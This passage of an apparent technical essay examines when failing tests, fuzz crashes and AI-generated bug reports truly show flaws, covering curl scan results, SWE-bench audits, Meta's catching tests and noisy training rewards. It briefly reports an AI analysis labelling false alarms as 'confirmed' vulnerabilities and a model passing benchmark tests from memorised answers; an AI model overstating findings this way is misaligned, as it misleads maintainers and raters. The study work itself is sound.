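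The share of drivers that met every listed requirement rose from 38.9% to 63.1%, but the number of crashes fell by only 2.6% to 8.1% across three batches of functions. Amusuo and colleagues examined 20 of the remaining crashes to find out why. Twelve occurred in functions that the agent had not analysed, and four in code that the target function called. Correcting the immediate input therefore doesn't prevent a crash if the driver also misuses something else.

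The other step checks crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen has already attributed to the project's code. A second agent reads the crash report, works out what conditions caused the crash, and searches the callers to see whether those conditions could arise from one of the program's normal entry points. It rejected 1,696 of 2,785 such crashes (61%). The rates in the three batches were 57.3%, 65.2% and 61.2%, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 57.3% to 61.3%.

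A large cut in crash reports is useful only if the discarded reports are false, and the evidence for that is weak. When Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses by hand, they judged only 10 reliable. The agent had often misunderstood where the crash occurred or failed to examine all the callers. The researchers also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes. It rejected 130 every time, accepted only 6 every time, and gave conflicting verdicts on most of the rest. Rewording the agent's instructions changed the results in 60% of cases. Even the consistent rejections could include real bugs, since the agent might make the same mistake three times, and nobody measured how many real bugs the filter discarded.

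Stricter requirements for drivers carry a similar risk. If LibRaw's own code sometimes built an incomplete `CrxImage` from a damaged photograph, a driver that always supplies a complete structure would never find the resulting crash. Amusuo and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they combine moderate restrictions with later filtering.

The agent also relies on reading the code to argue about what could happen, and never restores the real environment. For future work, Amusuo and colleagues suggest the stronger method of building the complete program and searching for an input at its normal entry point that causes the same crash. If the search succeeds, the rater has a file or request that anyone can try. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the right input may exist but be difficult to find.

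Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, turn this idea into a formal rule. Let $H$ be a driver, $b$ the random data it receives, and $A$ the place in the library where it crashes. Let $\mathcal{H}_{\text{pub}}$ be the set of drivers that use only the library's public functions and follow the rules for calling them. The driver $H$ is acceptable if

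$$\forall b, A:\ \text{crash}(H(b), A) \Rightarrow \exists H' \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{pub}},\ b':\ \text{crash}(H'(b'), A).$$

The rule requires that whenever $H$ crashes the library at some point, a driver that behaves like a legitimate user can crash it at the same point. $H$ may still call internal functions, which can be a quick way to find a problem, as long as the problem is also reachable from outside. One successful public driver satisfies the rule for a given crash, but no finite number of failed attempts can prove that such a driver doesn't exist. Sheng and colleagues therefore use a weaker automatic check for whether any chain of calls leads from a public function to the code in question. A real crash requires such a chain, but input checks along it may block the harmful input.

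Their system, QuartetFuzz, also checks its own drivers for mistakes before fuzzing. An AI agent picks the rules that a driver seems most likely to break and creates inputs to expose each violation. Together with an audit of 586 existing drivers, these checks stopped 58 crashes caused by the drivers. The system then submitted 42 bug reports, of which developers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected 2. Sheng and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 4.8% (2 of 42), but counting only the 31 reports with a clear outcome gives 6.5%. Both rates are far below the 70% for raw OSS-Fuzz-Gen crashes, but the two systems were tested on different functions and had different judges, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

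### A crash that no present caller can trigger

People sometimes agree on how a crash happens but disagree on whether it shows a bug. Amusuo and colleagues give an example from FlexBuffers, a compact data format. The function `flexbuffers::GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a block of data without checking that the block contains at least two, so it read outside the block when a driver passed it a single byte. The project's own tool, `flatc`, first calls a verification function that requires at least three bytes, so a file given to `flatc` cannot cause this crash. FalseCrashReducer rejected the crash as infeasible, but Amusuo and colleagues still describe the missing check as a bug in the function.

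There is a good case for calling the missing length check in `GetRoot` a flaw. FlexBuffers is a library, and other programs can use it without going through `flatc`. A programmer may forget the verification step when writing a new caller, or remove it from an existing one without realising that `GetRoot` depends on it. Untrusted data could then make the program read memory it should not. Checking the length inside `GetRoot` would take one comparison and protect all current and future callers.

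A library can reasonably verify data once, when it arrives, and let the inner functions trust it afterwards. Repeating every check in every function slows the program and makes the code harder to read. Some functions cannot check their input. `crxDecodePlane`, for example, has no general way to tell a valid memory address from a random number. If inner functions had to survive any possible argument, a critic could report a flaw in almost all of them, and the crashes that real users can trigger would be hard to find among the reports. Developers often take this view. FuzzingBrain gives the example of calling an internal function of the image library libpng in a state that no image file can produce, and says that projects usually close such reports because nobody can reproduce the crash through public functions.

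The two research teams' definitions don't settle the matter. Amusuo and colleagues count a crash as feasible if it can start from a function that nothing else in the project calls, ignoring tests, so their answer depends on how the project uses its code today. Sheng and colleagues consider how outsiders may use the public functions, which includes future callers, but only those who follow the library's rules. Under their definition, the answer for `GetRoot` depends on whether those rules require callers to verify the data first. FalseCrashReducer's agent had the same difficulty with another crash. Three public functions could trigger it, but the project used them correctly, and the agent reached opposite conclusions on different runs.

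Much of the disagreement disappears if the critic states its claim precisely. The driver demonstrates that `GetRoot` does not check the length of its input, but it can easily mislead a rater into believing the false claim that a malicious file can crash `flatc`. A rater can accept the narrower claim and then ask how much it matters. If `GetRoot` is documented as safe for any block of data, the missing check is already a flaw, whoever calls the function. If it is documented as requiring callers to verify the data first, the driver misuses it, and adding the check is an optional precaution.

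## Tests that check a misread specification

A test can run the real code in a normal environment, on input that real callers supply, and still mislead because its author misunderstood what the code should do. The expected value is then wrong, so correct code fails. Test C, for example, counts the end day although the specification excludes it.

Software testers call the difficulty of telling right results from wrong ones the oracle problem. It is mildest when a program crashes, because hardly any specification requires a crash, so a tester can usually treat one as wrong without knowing what the program is for. Barr and colleagues call this kind of general knowledge an implicit oracle. But most flaws don't cause a crash. If a function returns 2 where it should return 3, only someone who knows the function's purpose can tell that the result is wrong.

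Rerunning the test can't expose the mistake, because the test uses the same wrong expected value each time. The rater needs a source independent of the critic, such as the documentation, a developer, or another program trusted to do the same job.

Misunderstood requirements caused few of the failures that Filippelli and colleagues studied, but each test in their sample started from a report of a real bug. A critic that looks for flaws has no such report and must infer the requirements, so it has more chances to misunderstand them.

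### Five "confirmed" flaws in curl

In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, received a security analysis of about 178,000 lines of its code. Mythos, an Anthropic model that few outsiders could use at the time, had produced the analysis, which listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that after several hours of work, the security team accepted one finding as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

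The analysis made these mistakes even though its findings were checked. The full version, which Stenberg later published as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (2026), includes a verification standard with the heading "no false positives". Every finding had to involve data from a network, file or user, and the code had to be reachable in a normal build. No earlier check could block the harmful value, and the analysis had to state a concrete consequence. These are good tests of whether a behaviour occurs and what it leads to, but none of them covers whether curl's documentation already tells programmers to expect it.

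Two of the five findings came with working reproducers, programs that trigger the reported behaviour on demand. For the other three, the only evidence was a reading of the source code.

One reproducer tested a curl setting that lists revoked security certificates to reject. The setting has one version for ordinary connections and another for connections to a proxy, an intermediate server. Curl supports neither version when it uses the encryption library wolfSSL. The reproducer showed that curl refuses the ordinary version with an error but accepts the proxy version and ignores it. A programmer could easily conclude that curl was rejecting revoked proxy certificates when it wasn't.

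Anyone who reran the program would have seen the same result. But the expectation that curl should return an error in both cases came from comparing the two settings, and curl's manual already listed the proxy setting as supported only with other encryption libraries. A late entry in the analysis mentions this, but the finding kept its "confirmed" label.

The other reproducer looked more alarming. It set up a server that accepted Alice's key but not Bob's and made a transfer with Alice's key. A second transfer in the same program used Bob's key and succeeded because curl reused Alice's connection.

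Neither of the two findings with a reproducer was the vulnerability that the team accepted. curl's advisory, *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026), credits Mythos and concerns connections that start unencrypted and switch to encryption later. curl could reuse such a connection for a transfer that required stricter security settings. This matches one of the three findings without a reproducer. Of the other four findings, only one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg did not say which, but at least one of the two findings with a reproducer must have been a false alarm.

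Five findings are too few to show that reproducers are useless. Here the reproducers established what curl does, but the maintainers still had to decide whether it was supposed to do that. Their answer is open to some criticism, because a documented shortcoming can still hurt a programmer who hasn't read the manual, and an error message would be safer than silence. Those are reasons to improve curl's design, but they don't show that curl has a vulnerability, which the analysis claimed to have confirmed.

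In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that examines open-source projects, sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that 3 were not bugs. The last finding treated the correct behaviour as wrong and the wrong behaviour as correct, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

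How often these reports were wrong depends on which claim the rater is judging. Only 4 of the 45 (9%) failed to identify any problem, but 40 (89%) failed to identify a vulnerability. The second figure is partly due to curl's maintainers, who had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of these reports might have passed a few months earlier. Stenberg writes in an earlier post, *ignore the slop*, that AI tools now often supply good reproducers but, like human reporters, still misjudge when a bug is a vulnerability.

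### Tests written from faulty code

When there is no written specification, a critic may infer one from the code. If the code is faulty, the inferred specification may include the fault. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They asked 11 language models from 2025 to write tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, showing them either the buggy or the fixed version of each method, and ran every test on both versions.

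A test is "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one. It is "effective" if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one (a fail-to-pass test). The average results below count two of the models twice because they ran both with and without a reasoning mode.

| Kind of test | Model saw the buggy code | Model saw the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided | 137.69 (3.84%) | 16.46 (0.46%) |
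| Effective | 104.15 (2.98%) | 304.08 (8.51%) |

`StringUtils.equals` should compare two pieces of text by their contents, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The buggy version returned false whenever the types differed. A model given this version treated the bug as intended behavior and wrote a test asserting that "abc" stored in one type does not equal "abc" stored in another.

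Reasoning models wrote misguided tests from buggy code at a rate of 4.61%, compared with 2.94% for other models. Models that wrote more effective tests from fixed code also tended to write more misguided ones from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of that correlation arises because certain models write more tests overall, but it was still 0.72 when Zhao, Zhou and Cohen compared rates rather than counts. A plausible explanation is that models that follow code closely also follow its mistakes.

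The researchers looked for the same effect in the probabilities that models assign to text. For a test $T$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_{|T|}$ and a piece of code $C$, they calculated the average log probability per token:

$$S(T, C) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \log P(t_i \mid C, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

DeepSeek-V3 scored tests written by other developers' models. Misguided tests had an average log-probability per token of −1.21 alongside the buggy code and −1.31 alongside the fixed code. If these are natural logarithms, each token of a misguided test was on average about 10% more probable with the buggy code. Effective tests showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.30 with the buggy code and −1.23 with the fixed code.

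In another condition, a model first wrote a short description of what the method should do, and the model writing the tests saw this description instead of the method. The average number of misguided tests fell to 113, and the number of effective tests rose to 187. Showing both the description and the buggy code gave 146 misguided tests, slightly more than showing the code alone. The description didn't eliminate misguided tests, because a model wrote it after reading the faulty method and sometimes copied the fault into it.

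A misguided test causes no trouble until somebody corrects the code. Suppose a model reads the faulty `days_between` and writes a test that expects one day between 28 February and 1 March 2028. The test passes. When a developer later adds the missing leap-year rule, the function returns 2 and the test fails.

A critic reviewing the new version could present this as strong evidence. The test passed before the change and fails after it, which is how developers normally recognise that a change has broken something. A rater could repeat the comparison as a control run, but that would show only that the new rule changed the result, not which result was right.

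Such failures would be fairly common if the figures for these Java methods held more widely. On average, 6.23% of the tests that passed on the buggy code failed on the developers' fix, and the model wrote at least one such test for about 62 of the 318 methods. These failures can still be useful, because other programs may depend on the old result and need changes too. But a rater who takes the failure as proof that the fix is flawed will reject a correct repair. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen did not show the tests to raters, so their study does not measure how often people would make that mistake.

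### Tests that demand more than the specification

A misguided test contradicts the intended behaviour, so no correct program can pass it. Other tests accept some correct programs and reject others, because they check for behaviour that the specification doesn't require. Both kinds have an incomplete oracle in Barr and colleagues' sense, so a failure doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

The largest body of evidence on tests that demand too much comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes tests the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI found that the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the described problem. It therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and built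 SWE-bench Verified from 500 that seemed sound.

Many of those 500 were not sound either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems:

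- 35.5% had tests that insisted on particular implementation details.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model had struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, so 16% of the full 500 would be faulty even if the other 362 were all sound.

One problem was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests imported it by name, but the problem description never mentioned that name. A solution that drew the diagrams correctly but had no function by that name would stop with an import error before any test could check it.

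Another problem concerned SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers had fixed three separate issues at once and tested all three, but the problem description covered only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two. Those tests could reveal real defects in the function, but they were poor evidence against the submitted change, because nobody had asked the models to fix those defects.

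Some models passed tests of this kind because they had learned the answer in training. One Django problem needed a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly require. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that a later version of Django introduced the parameter. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

All these tests met the fail-to-pass standard that SWE-bench uses to select tests. If the developers' fix is correct, this standard guarantees that at least one correct program can pass the test, but not that every correct program can. A critic could therefore rewrite a correct function in another correct way and write a test that only the new version passes. The test would fail before the change and pass after it, even though the original function had no flaw.

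OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, citing evidence that models have memorised fewer of its answers. That is little evidence about whether the new tests demand too much. The audit examined tests for grading solutions, so it does not estimate how often an AI critic would write a test that demands too much. It does show that the fault is hard to spot, because three engineers had originally reviewed each of the faulty problems.

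### When careful readers disagree

Sometimes the specification allows more than one right answer, unlike in the examples so far. If the description of `days_between` had been only "the number of days from start to end", a hotel manager might count 2 days from 1 March to 3 March, and someone who rents out cars by the calendar day might count 3. A test that expects 3 would fail on a function that returns 2, even though both answers fit the description.

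The Mythos analysis of curl contains a real example. A website proves its identity with a certificate that lists the names it covers. An asterisk can stand for part of a name, so a certificate for `*.example.com` covers `www.example.com`. The analysis built curl with five encryption libraries and gave each build the same odd certificates. Three of the results follow.

| Name in certificate | Address requested | OpenSSL, GnuTLS and rustls | mbedTLS | wolfSSL | Expected |
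|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*` | `localhost` | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| `127.0.0.1`, listed as a name | `127.0.0.1` | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| `*.localhost` | `a.localhost` | Reject | Accept | Accept | ? |

The question mark is in the original. According to the analysis, accepting a bare `*` violates RFC 6125, the internet standard for matching these names. A failing test for that case would show a flaw, although the flaw might be in wolfSSL as much as in curl. Accepting `*.localhost` arguably follows the standard. curl's own matching code, which it uses with OpenSSL, rejects that pattern because it requires at least two dots, which is stricter than the standard.

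A critic could write a test that requires curl to reject `*.localhost`, which would fail with wolfSSL, or one that requires curl to accept it, which would fail with OpenSSL. Both tests would run properly on unaltered code. Counting the libraries on each side wouldn't show what the specification requires either, because three libraries can share a cautious policy that the specification doesn't require.

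This could still be considered a flaw, because the same program may trust a server when run on one computer and refuse it when run on another. A user could reasonably object to that, whichever rule is better. But a programmer who chooses an encryption library might expect that library's rules, and the standard seems to permit both rules. The difference matters little in practice, because public certificate authorities don't issue such certificates and only private networks are likely to use them.

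A failing test shows a flaw in the code if the result is wrong under every reasonable reading of the specification. If the result is wrong under only one reading, the test shows only that the code doesn't follow that reading. The flaw may then be in the specification, particularly if people need to rely on the point it leaves unclear. There may also be no flaw, because specifications often leave choices open on purpose. For example, DuckDB doesn't guarantee the order of rows.

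Sometimes the developers decide that the specification was wrong. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg describes an AI tool that examined curl's `Curl_resolv` function. A comment above the function implied that callers could leave out one of its arguments, but the code would crash if they did. A test that left it out would have crashed every time, and the crash alone would have seemed a sufficient oracle. The maintainers replied that the argument had never been optional and corrected the comment. Stenberg notes that outdated comments can mislead such tools into reporting faults that the code doesn't have.

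People can also agree on the specification and the test but disagree on what to call the result. Also from Stenberg's blog, *a CVE dispute* (2026) concerns a bug in the code that compares addresses with certificate names. curl accepted a certificate for `*.example.com` when the requested address was `.example.com`, with nothing before the first dot. The standard forbids this match, and the maintainers fixed the code and added tests in December 2025.

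The reporter wanted the bug listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers refused because the internet's naming system doesn't allow an address that begins with a dot. An attack would have required someone with privileges on the victim's computer to define the address there, as well as an impostor server with a matching certificate. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which decides such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE agreed with the maintainers. The new tests failed before the fix and passed after it, and they showed a real bug, but they couldn't show whether it counted as a vulnerability.

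## How far a failing test should change a rater's mind

A failing test can mislead and still be evidence. How much it should count depends on three rates. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of items that have the claimed flaw. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of flawed items on which the test fails. Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items on which the test fails anyway, whether because of a missing file, a bad mock or a misread specification. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a failure comes from an item with the flaw:

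$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)a}.$$

Suppose a critic claims a flaw in each of 1,000 programs and attaches a test to every claim, but only 50 of the programs (5%) have the claimed flaw. The tests fail on 30 of the 50 flawed programs (60%) and 95 of the 950 sound ones (10%). Flawed programs therefore account for 30 of the 125 failures, or 24%.

A rater who sees one of these failures should be nearly five times as suspicious as before, but should still think the program is probably sound. A rater who has only this evidence and feels 80% sure of the flaw is overtrusting the test, that is, believing in the flaw more strongly than the evidence warrants. The test fails on 10% of sound programs, but the rater doesn't know whether this program is sound, so that figure alone doesn't give the chance that the flaw is real. It is easy to overlook this and assume that a failing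 test is right 90% of the time.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the test, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 19. A failure multiplies them by $d/a$, which is 6 here, so they become 6 to 19. For a failure to make a flaw more likely than not, $d/a$ would have to exceed 19. With a detection rate of 60%, that requires a false-alarm rate below about 3.2%.

### When flaws are rare

The table shows the chance of a real flaw after a failure, keeping the detection rate at 60%.

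| False-alarm rate | If 5% of items are flawed | If 50% of items are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 75% |
| 10% | 24% | 86% |
| 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 76% | 98% |

When half the items are flawed, a failure on even a poor test usually indicates a real flaw, but when 5% are flawed, it usually does so only if the false-alarm rate is low. Improving detection helps less than reducing false alarms. If the tests in the example caught every flaw instead of 60%, the chance that a failure indicates a real flaw would rise from 24% to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 39%.

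Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through an extreme case in which a small computer network records a million events a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. Even if an alarm catches all 20 and goes off for only one harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it goes off for one harmless event in 1,000, about 98% are false. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore such an alarm, which is the opposite mistake to trusting it too much and lets real attacks through.

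A control run can make a failing test stronger evidence of a real flaw. Suppose that running each test on a second version of the code exposes 80% of the false alarms in the example and discards no tests that found a real flaw. The false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance that the flaw is real rises from 24% to 61%. These rates must account for everything the critic did to produce the test. If it tried many tests and attached the one that failed, the false-alarm rate is higher than for a single attempt.

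### Finding out the real rates

Raters rarely know any of the three rates. Evaluations that generate tests only for buggy code, such as the one in *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), can't measure a false-alarm rate.

Benchmarks that do include sound code often include far too much flawed code. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, collected 77 code changes that had broken something and 77 that apparently hadn't, and asked several systems to tell them apart. The coding agent Claude Code flagged 45 changes, of which 32 (71%) were bad. The other 13 were 17% of the apparently clean changes. If only 5% of changes were bad and an agent flagged bad and clean changes at these same rates, about 11% of the flagged changes would be bad.

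A false-alarm rate may not carry over from one collection of code to another. ORION, Fu and colleagues' system, generates tests and compares their results before and after a change. It flagged 34 of the 77 clean changes in a benchmark. At that rate it would have flagged more than 600 of the 1,459 recent changes they tried it on next, but it flagged only 28. Of these, 19 still reproduced on the current code, 9 of the 19 looked like real bugs, and maintainers have confirmed 8.

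Researchers can sometimes skip the separate rates and count how many failures turn out to be real. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies of large industrial test suites in which faulty or outdated tests caused 27% to 53% of failures in car electronics and 27% to 46% at Huawei. The other 47% to 73% of failures came from something other than the test.

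Generated tests seem to do much worse. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, had a language model write tests for proposed changes to Python projects and ran each test on the old and new code. In a sample of 164 tests whose output differed, only 25 (15%) showed a change the developers had not intended. In one of the 25, the scientific library SciPy began to return 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same data, although the developers had only meant to support another way of storing data.

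Pradel then had a model read the developers' description of each change and decide whether the difference was intended. With that question alone, the model found 91% of the unintended differences, but only 24% of the differences it flagged as unintended really were. With four further questions, such as whether the test used legal inputs and whether the difference was large enough to matter, 58% of the flagged differences were unintended, but the model found only 60% of all the unintended ones. An unintended difference may also be an improvement, since 11 of the 30 changes with unintended effects that the system found had accidentally fixed an old bug.

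### Weak and strong catches at Meta

The most informative figures come from Meta, which has used generated tests on proposed changes to its own software. Developers usually want a new test to pass, so it can reveal whether a later change breaks something. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this a hardening test and contrast it with a catching test, which fails because a change is faulty, ideally before the change goes into use.

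In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report on a system that generates catching tests. They collect only tests that pass on the version before a proposed change, and they call a test a weak catch if it fails on the change. A weak catch is a strong catch if the test should fail because the change introduced a bug, and a false alarm otherwise.

The more successful of their two methods begins with what the engineer was trying to do:

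1. A language model reads the changed code, its title and its summary, and infers the purpose of the change.
2. The model lists mistakes that an engineer might make in pursuing that purpose.
3. For each mistake, it writes a mutant, a copy of the old code with that mistake inserted.
4. It writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant.
5. The system runs the test on the engineer's actual change. If the test fails, it is a weak catch.

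The other method skips the first three steps and treats the engineer's change as a mutant. The model looks for a test that passes before the change and fails after it. Becker and colleagues compared both methods against hardening tests written for the old code and against another tool's tests that happened to fail on the change.

| How the test arose | Tests | Weak catches |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by coincidence | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) |
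| Hardening tests, three variants | 6,693 | 109 (1.6%) |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) |
| Inferred purpose and likely mistakes | 811 | 52 (6.4%) |
| All | 22,126 | 231 (1.0%) |

A method that produces more weak catches is better only if enough of them are strong. To find out, the researchers picked promising weak catches and asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight (19.5%) were strong catches. Four of these caught changes that would have caused serious failures in use. The engineers added safeguards in response to two others and abandoned the changes behind the remaining two.

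With only 41 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 10% to 34%. The reports date from September and October 2025, while the tests in the table cover other periods, so the figures don't show 231 weak catches being narrowed down to 41 reports and then to 8 bugs.

The 19.5% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary weak catches, because the system concentrates on changes that another model has marked as risky, which raises the base rate, and because people chose which catches to report. Becker and colleagues write that almost all weak catches were false alarms, so the rate among all of them was much lower.

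### Filtering the false alarms

Two kinds of filter helped the researchers choose. The first applies fixed rules to the changed code, the test and the record of the run. The researchers wrote these rules after examining 600 weak catches by hand, and they listed 14 signs of a false alarm.

| Sign | Likelihood of a false alarm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the tests has failed | High | The problem is in the infrastructure |
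| The mock is broken | High | Language models often write faulty mocks |
| The failure appears to involve a mock | Medium | The mock may not be the cause |
| The test requires a certain number of calls to a function | High | Correct code could make more or fewer calls |
| The test requires stored values in a fixed order | High | Correct code could use another order |
| The new code reports that a feature is "not implemented" | High | The engineer almost certainly meant it to |
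| The run shows signs of flakiness | Low | The signs are only suggestive |

Other rules describe signs of a real bug. For instance, if the engineer only meant to reorganise the code, any change in its behaviour is suspicious. A value that switches from true to false is also suspicious if the engineer has not edited the expression that sets it.

The second filter uses language models. Each model receives the test, the result of the run, the changed code and the inferred purpose. One model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the failure is unexpected, and the system turns the probability of that answer into a score from −1 to 1. Several models also rate the chance of a real bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median rating.

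Becker and colleagues report that when these scores were low, the models were more than 98% precise in identifying false alarms, but they caution in a footnote against giving this figure much weight. If 588 of 600 weak catches are false alarms, a filter that rejects all 600 without examining them is also right 98% of the time. Axelsson noticed the same effect in intrusion detection, where the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct because break-ins are rare.

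The researchers care more that the filters saved about 70% of the work of reviewing weak catches. They believe the filters rejected no strong catches, but to confirm this they would need to know the share of strong catches rejected, which the precision figure doesn't measure.

They also checked whether the filters scored changes that engineers had accepted differently from those they had rejected or abandoned. Five of six comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction for tests that treated the change as a mutant, but only one of six did for tests based on the inferred purpose. This is weak support, because engineers abandon changes for many reasons and accept some that contain bugs. The rule-based and model-based filters also hardly agreed with each other. The researchers suggest that the filters pick up different kinds of evidence, but at least one of them could also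 be adding a lot of noise.

### Why one in five was good enough

Engineers at Meta could use a signal that was wrong four times out of five because they could check it so quickly. The researchers first told them what had changed and asked whether it was expected, rather than showing them a test and asking them to find the bug. For example, the researchers might write that an expression used to be true and was now false. Engineers who had intended the change could dismiss the message in seconds, and none needed more than a few minutes.

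Engineers had to look at the test only if the change surprised them. In a public summary, Meta presents this as a way to spare engineers from reading or writing test code. The system also runs overnight on the previous day's changes, so the engineers still remember what they intended and can usually answer questions about it that an outsider would have to investigate.

Some differences take much longer to judge. If a few elements of a large data structure appear in a new order, the engineer may need to find out what else relies on that order. Becker and colleagues estimate that they could tolerate ten times as many false alarms per real bug for a simple true-or-false change as for a reordering like this. Their rules therefore score a suspicious change higher if it is easy to dismiss, even though that doesn't make it more likely to be a bug.

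OpenAI uses the formula $pS - V - (1-p)F$ to decide whether to show a finding to a developer. With a true rate $p$ of 19.5%, engineers check about five reports for every real bug. If each check takes five minutes ($V$) and a dismissed false alarm does no further damage ($F = 0$), the reports are worthwhile as long as finding a bug saves more than about 26 minutes ($S$). Finding a bug that would have caused a serious failure probably saves far more. If each check took an hour, finding a bug would have to save more than five hours.

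### When the verdict becomes a training label

A rater whose verdict becomes a training label, by contrast, usually didn't write the program and can't say from memory what its author intended. If the rater believes a false alarm, the mistake goes into the training data and perhaps nobody ever checks it, so $F$ is no longer close to zero.

In the example of 1,000 programs, a rater who believes every failing test and passes everything else marks 95 sound programs as flawed and misses 20 flawed ones, making 115 mistakes. A rater who ignores the tests and marks every program as sound makes only 50 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a rater with no other evidence should still mark a program as sound after seeing its test fail.

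Yet the labels with 115 mistakes are more useful for training. *Rate or Fate?*, a paper on learning from unreliable automatic checkers, shows why. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training in which a checker rewards some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Whether the model improves depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that receive a reward and FPR is the share of wrong answers that do. If $J$ is above zero, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. The rater who believes every failure rewards 90% of the sound programs and 40% of the flawed ones, so $J$ is 0.5. The rater who marks everything as sound rewards 100% of both, so $J$ is 0. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula at all.

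This is a good argument against throwing away weak evidence, but it assumes that the mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that random mistakes mostly just slow learning. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 5% to 72% even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4.

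Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more harm, because a model can learn the pattern. Suppose a critic's tests always require database rows in a fixed order that the specification doesn't ask for, and the rater believes them. Correct programs that return the rows in another order will lose their reward every time, so the model may learn to sort the rows needlessly. Many false alarms in generated tests have regular causes like this. If developers also train the critic on the rater's verdicts, it can learn which false alarms the rater believes.

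## Why raters may believe evidence that runs too readily

A rater overtrusts an artifact if it raises their confidence in the claimed flaw more than it should. The rater who felt 80% sure of a flaw when the failing test justified only 24% was overconfident by 56 percentage points.

The test may not be to blame for that whole gap. Suppose the rater had wrongly assumed from the start that half the programs were flawed. The test should multiply the odds of a flaw by 6, which would take this rater from 50% to 86%. If they stop at 80%, they have given the test slightly too little weight, and their real mistake is the starting estimate. To separate the two mistakes, researchers need to know the rater's confidence before seeing the artifact, $p_0$, and afterwards, $p_1$. A rater who knows only that the test failed has overtrusted it if

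$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)} > \frac{d}{a},$$

where $d$ is the test's detection rate and $a$ its false-alarm rate. A rater who moves from 5% to 80% has multiplied the odds by 76 instead of 6.

### Similar mistakes with other causes

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. A rater with this bias would believe an AI critic with or without a test, and would doubt the critique more after learning that a colleague had written it. A rater who instead overtrusts artifacts would believe the failing test no matter who wrote it.

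Fluent writing can also persuade people. In a survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), one developer merged an AI-written change after skimming it, because the model had written a confident summary of the unusual cases the change supposedly handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Removing the test from a critique would not protect a rater from a confident tone.

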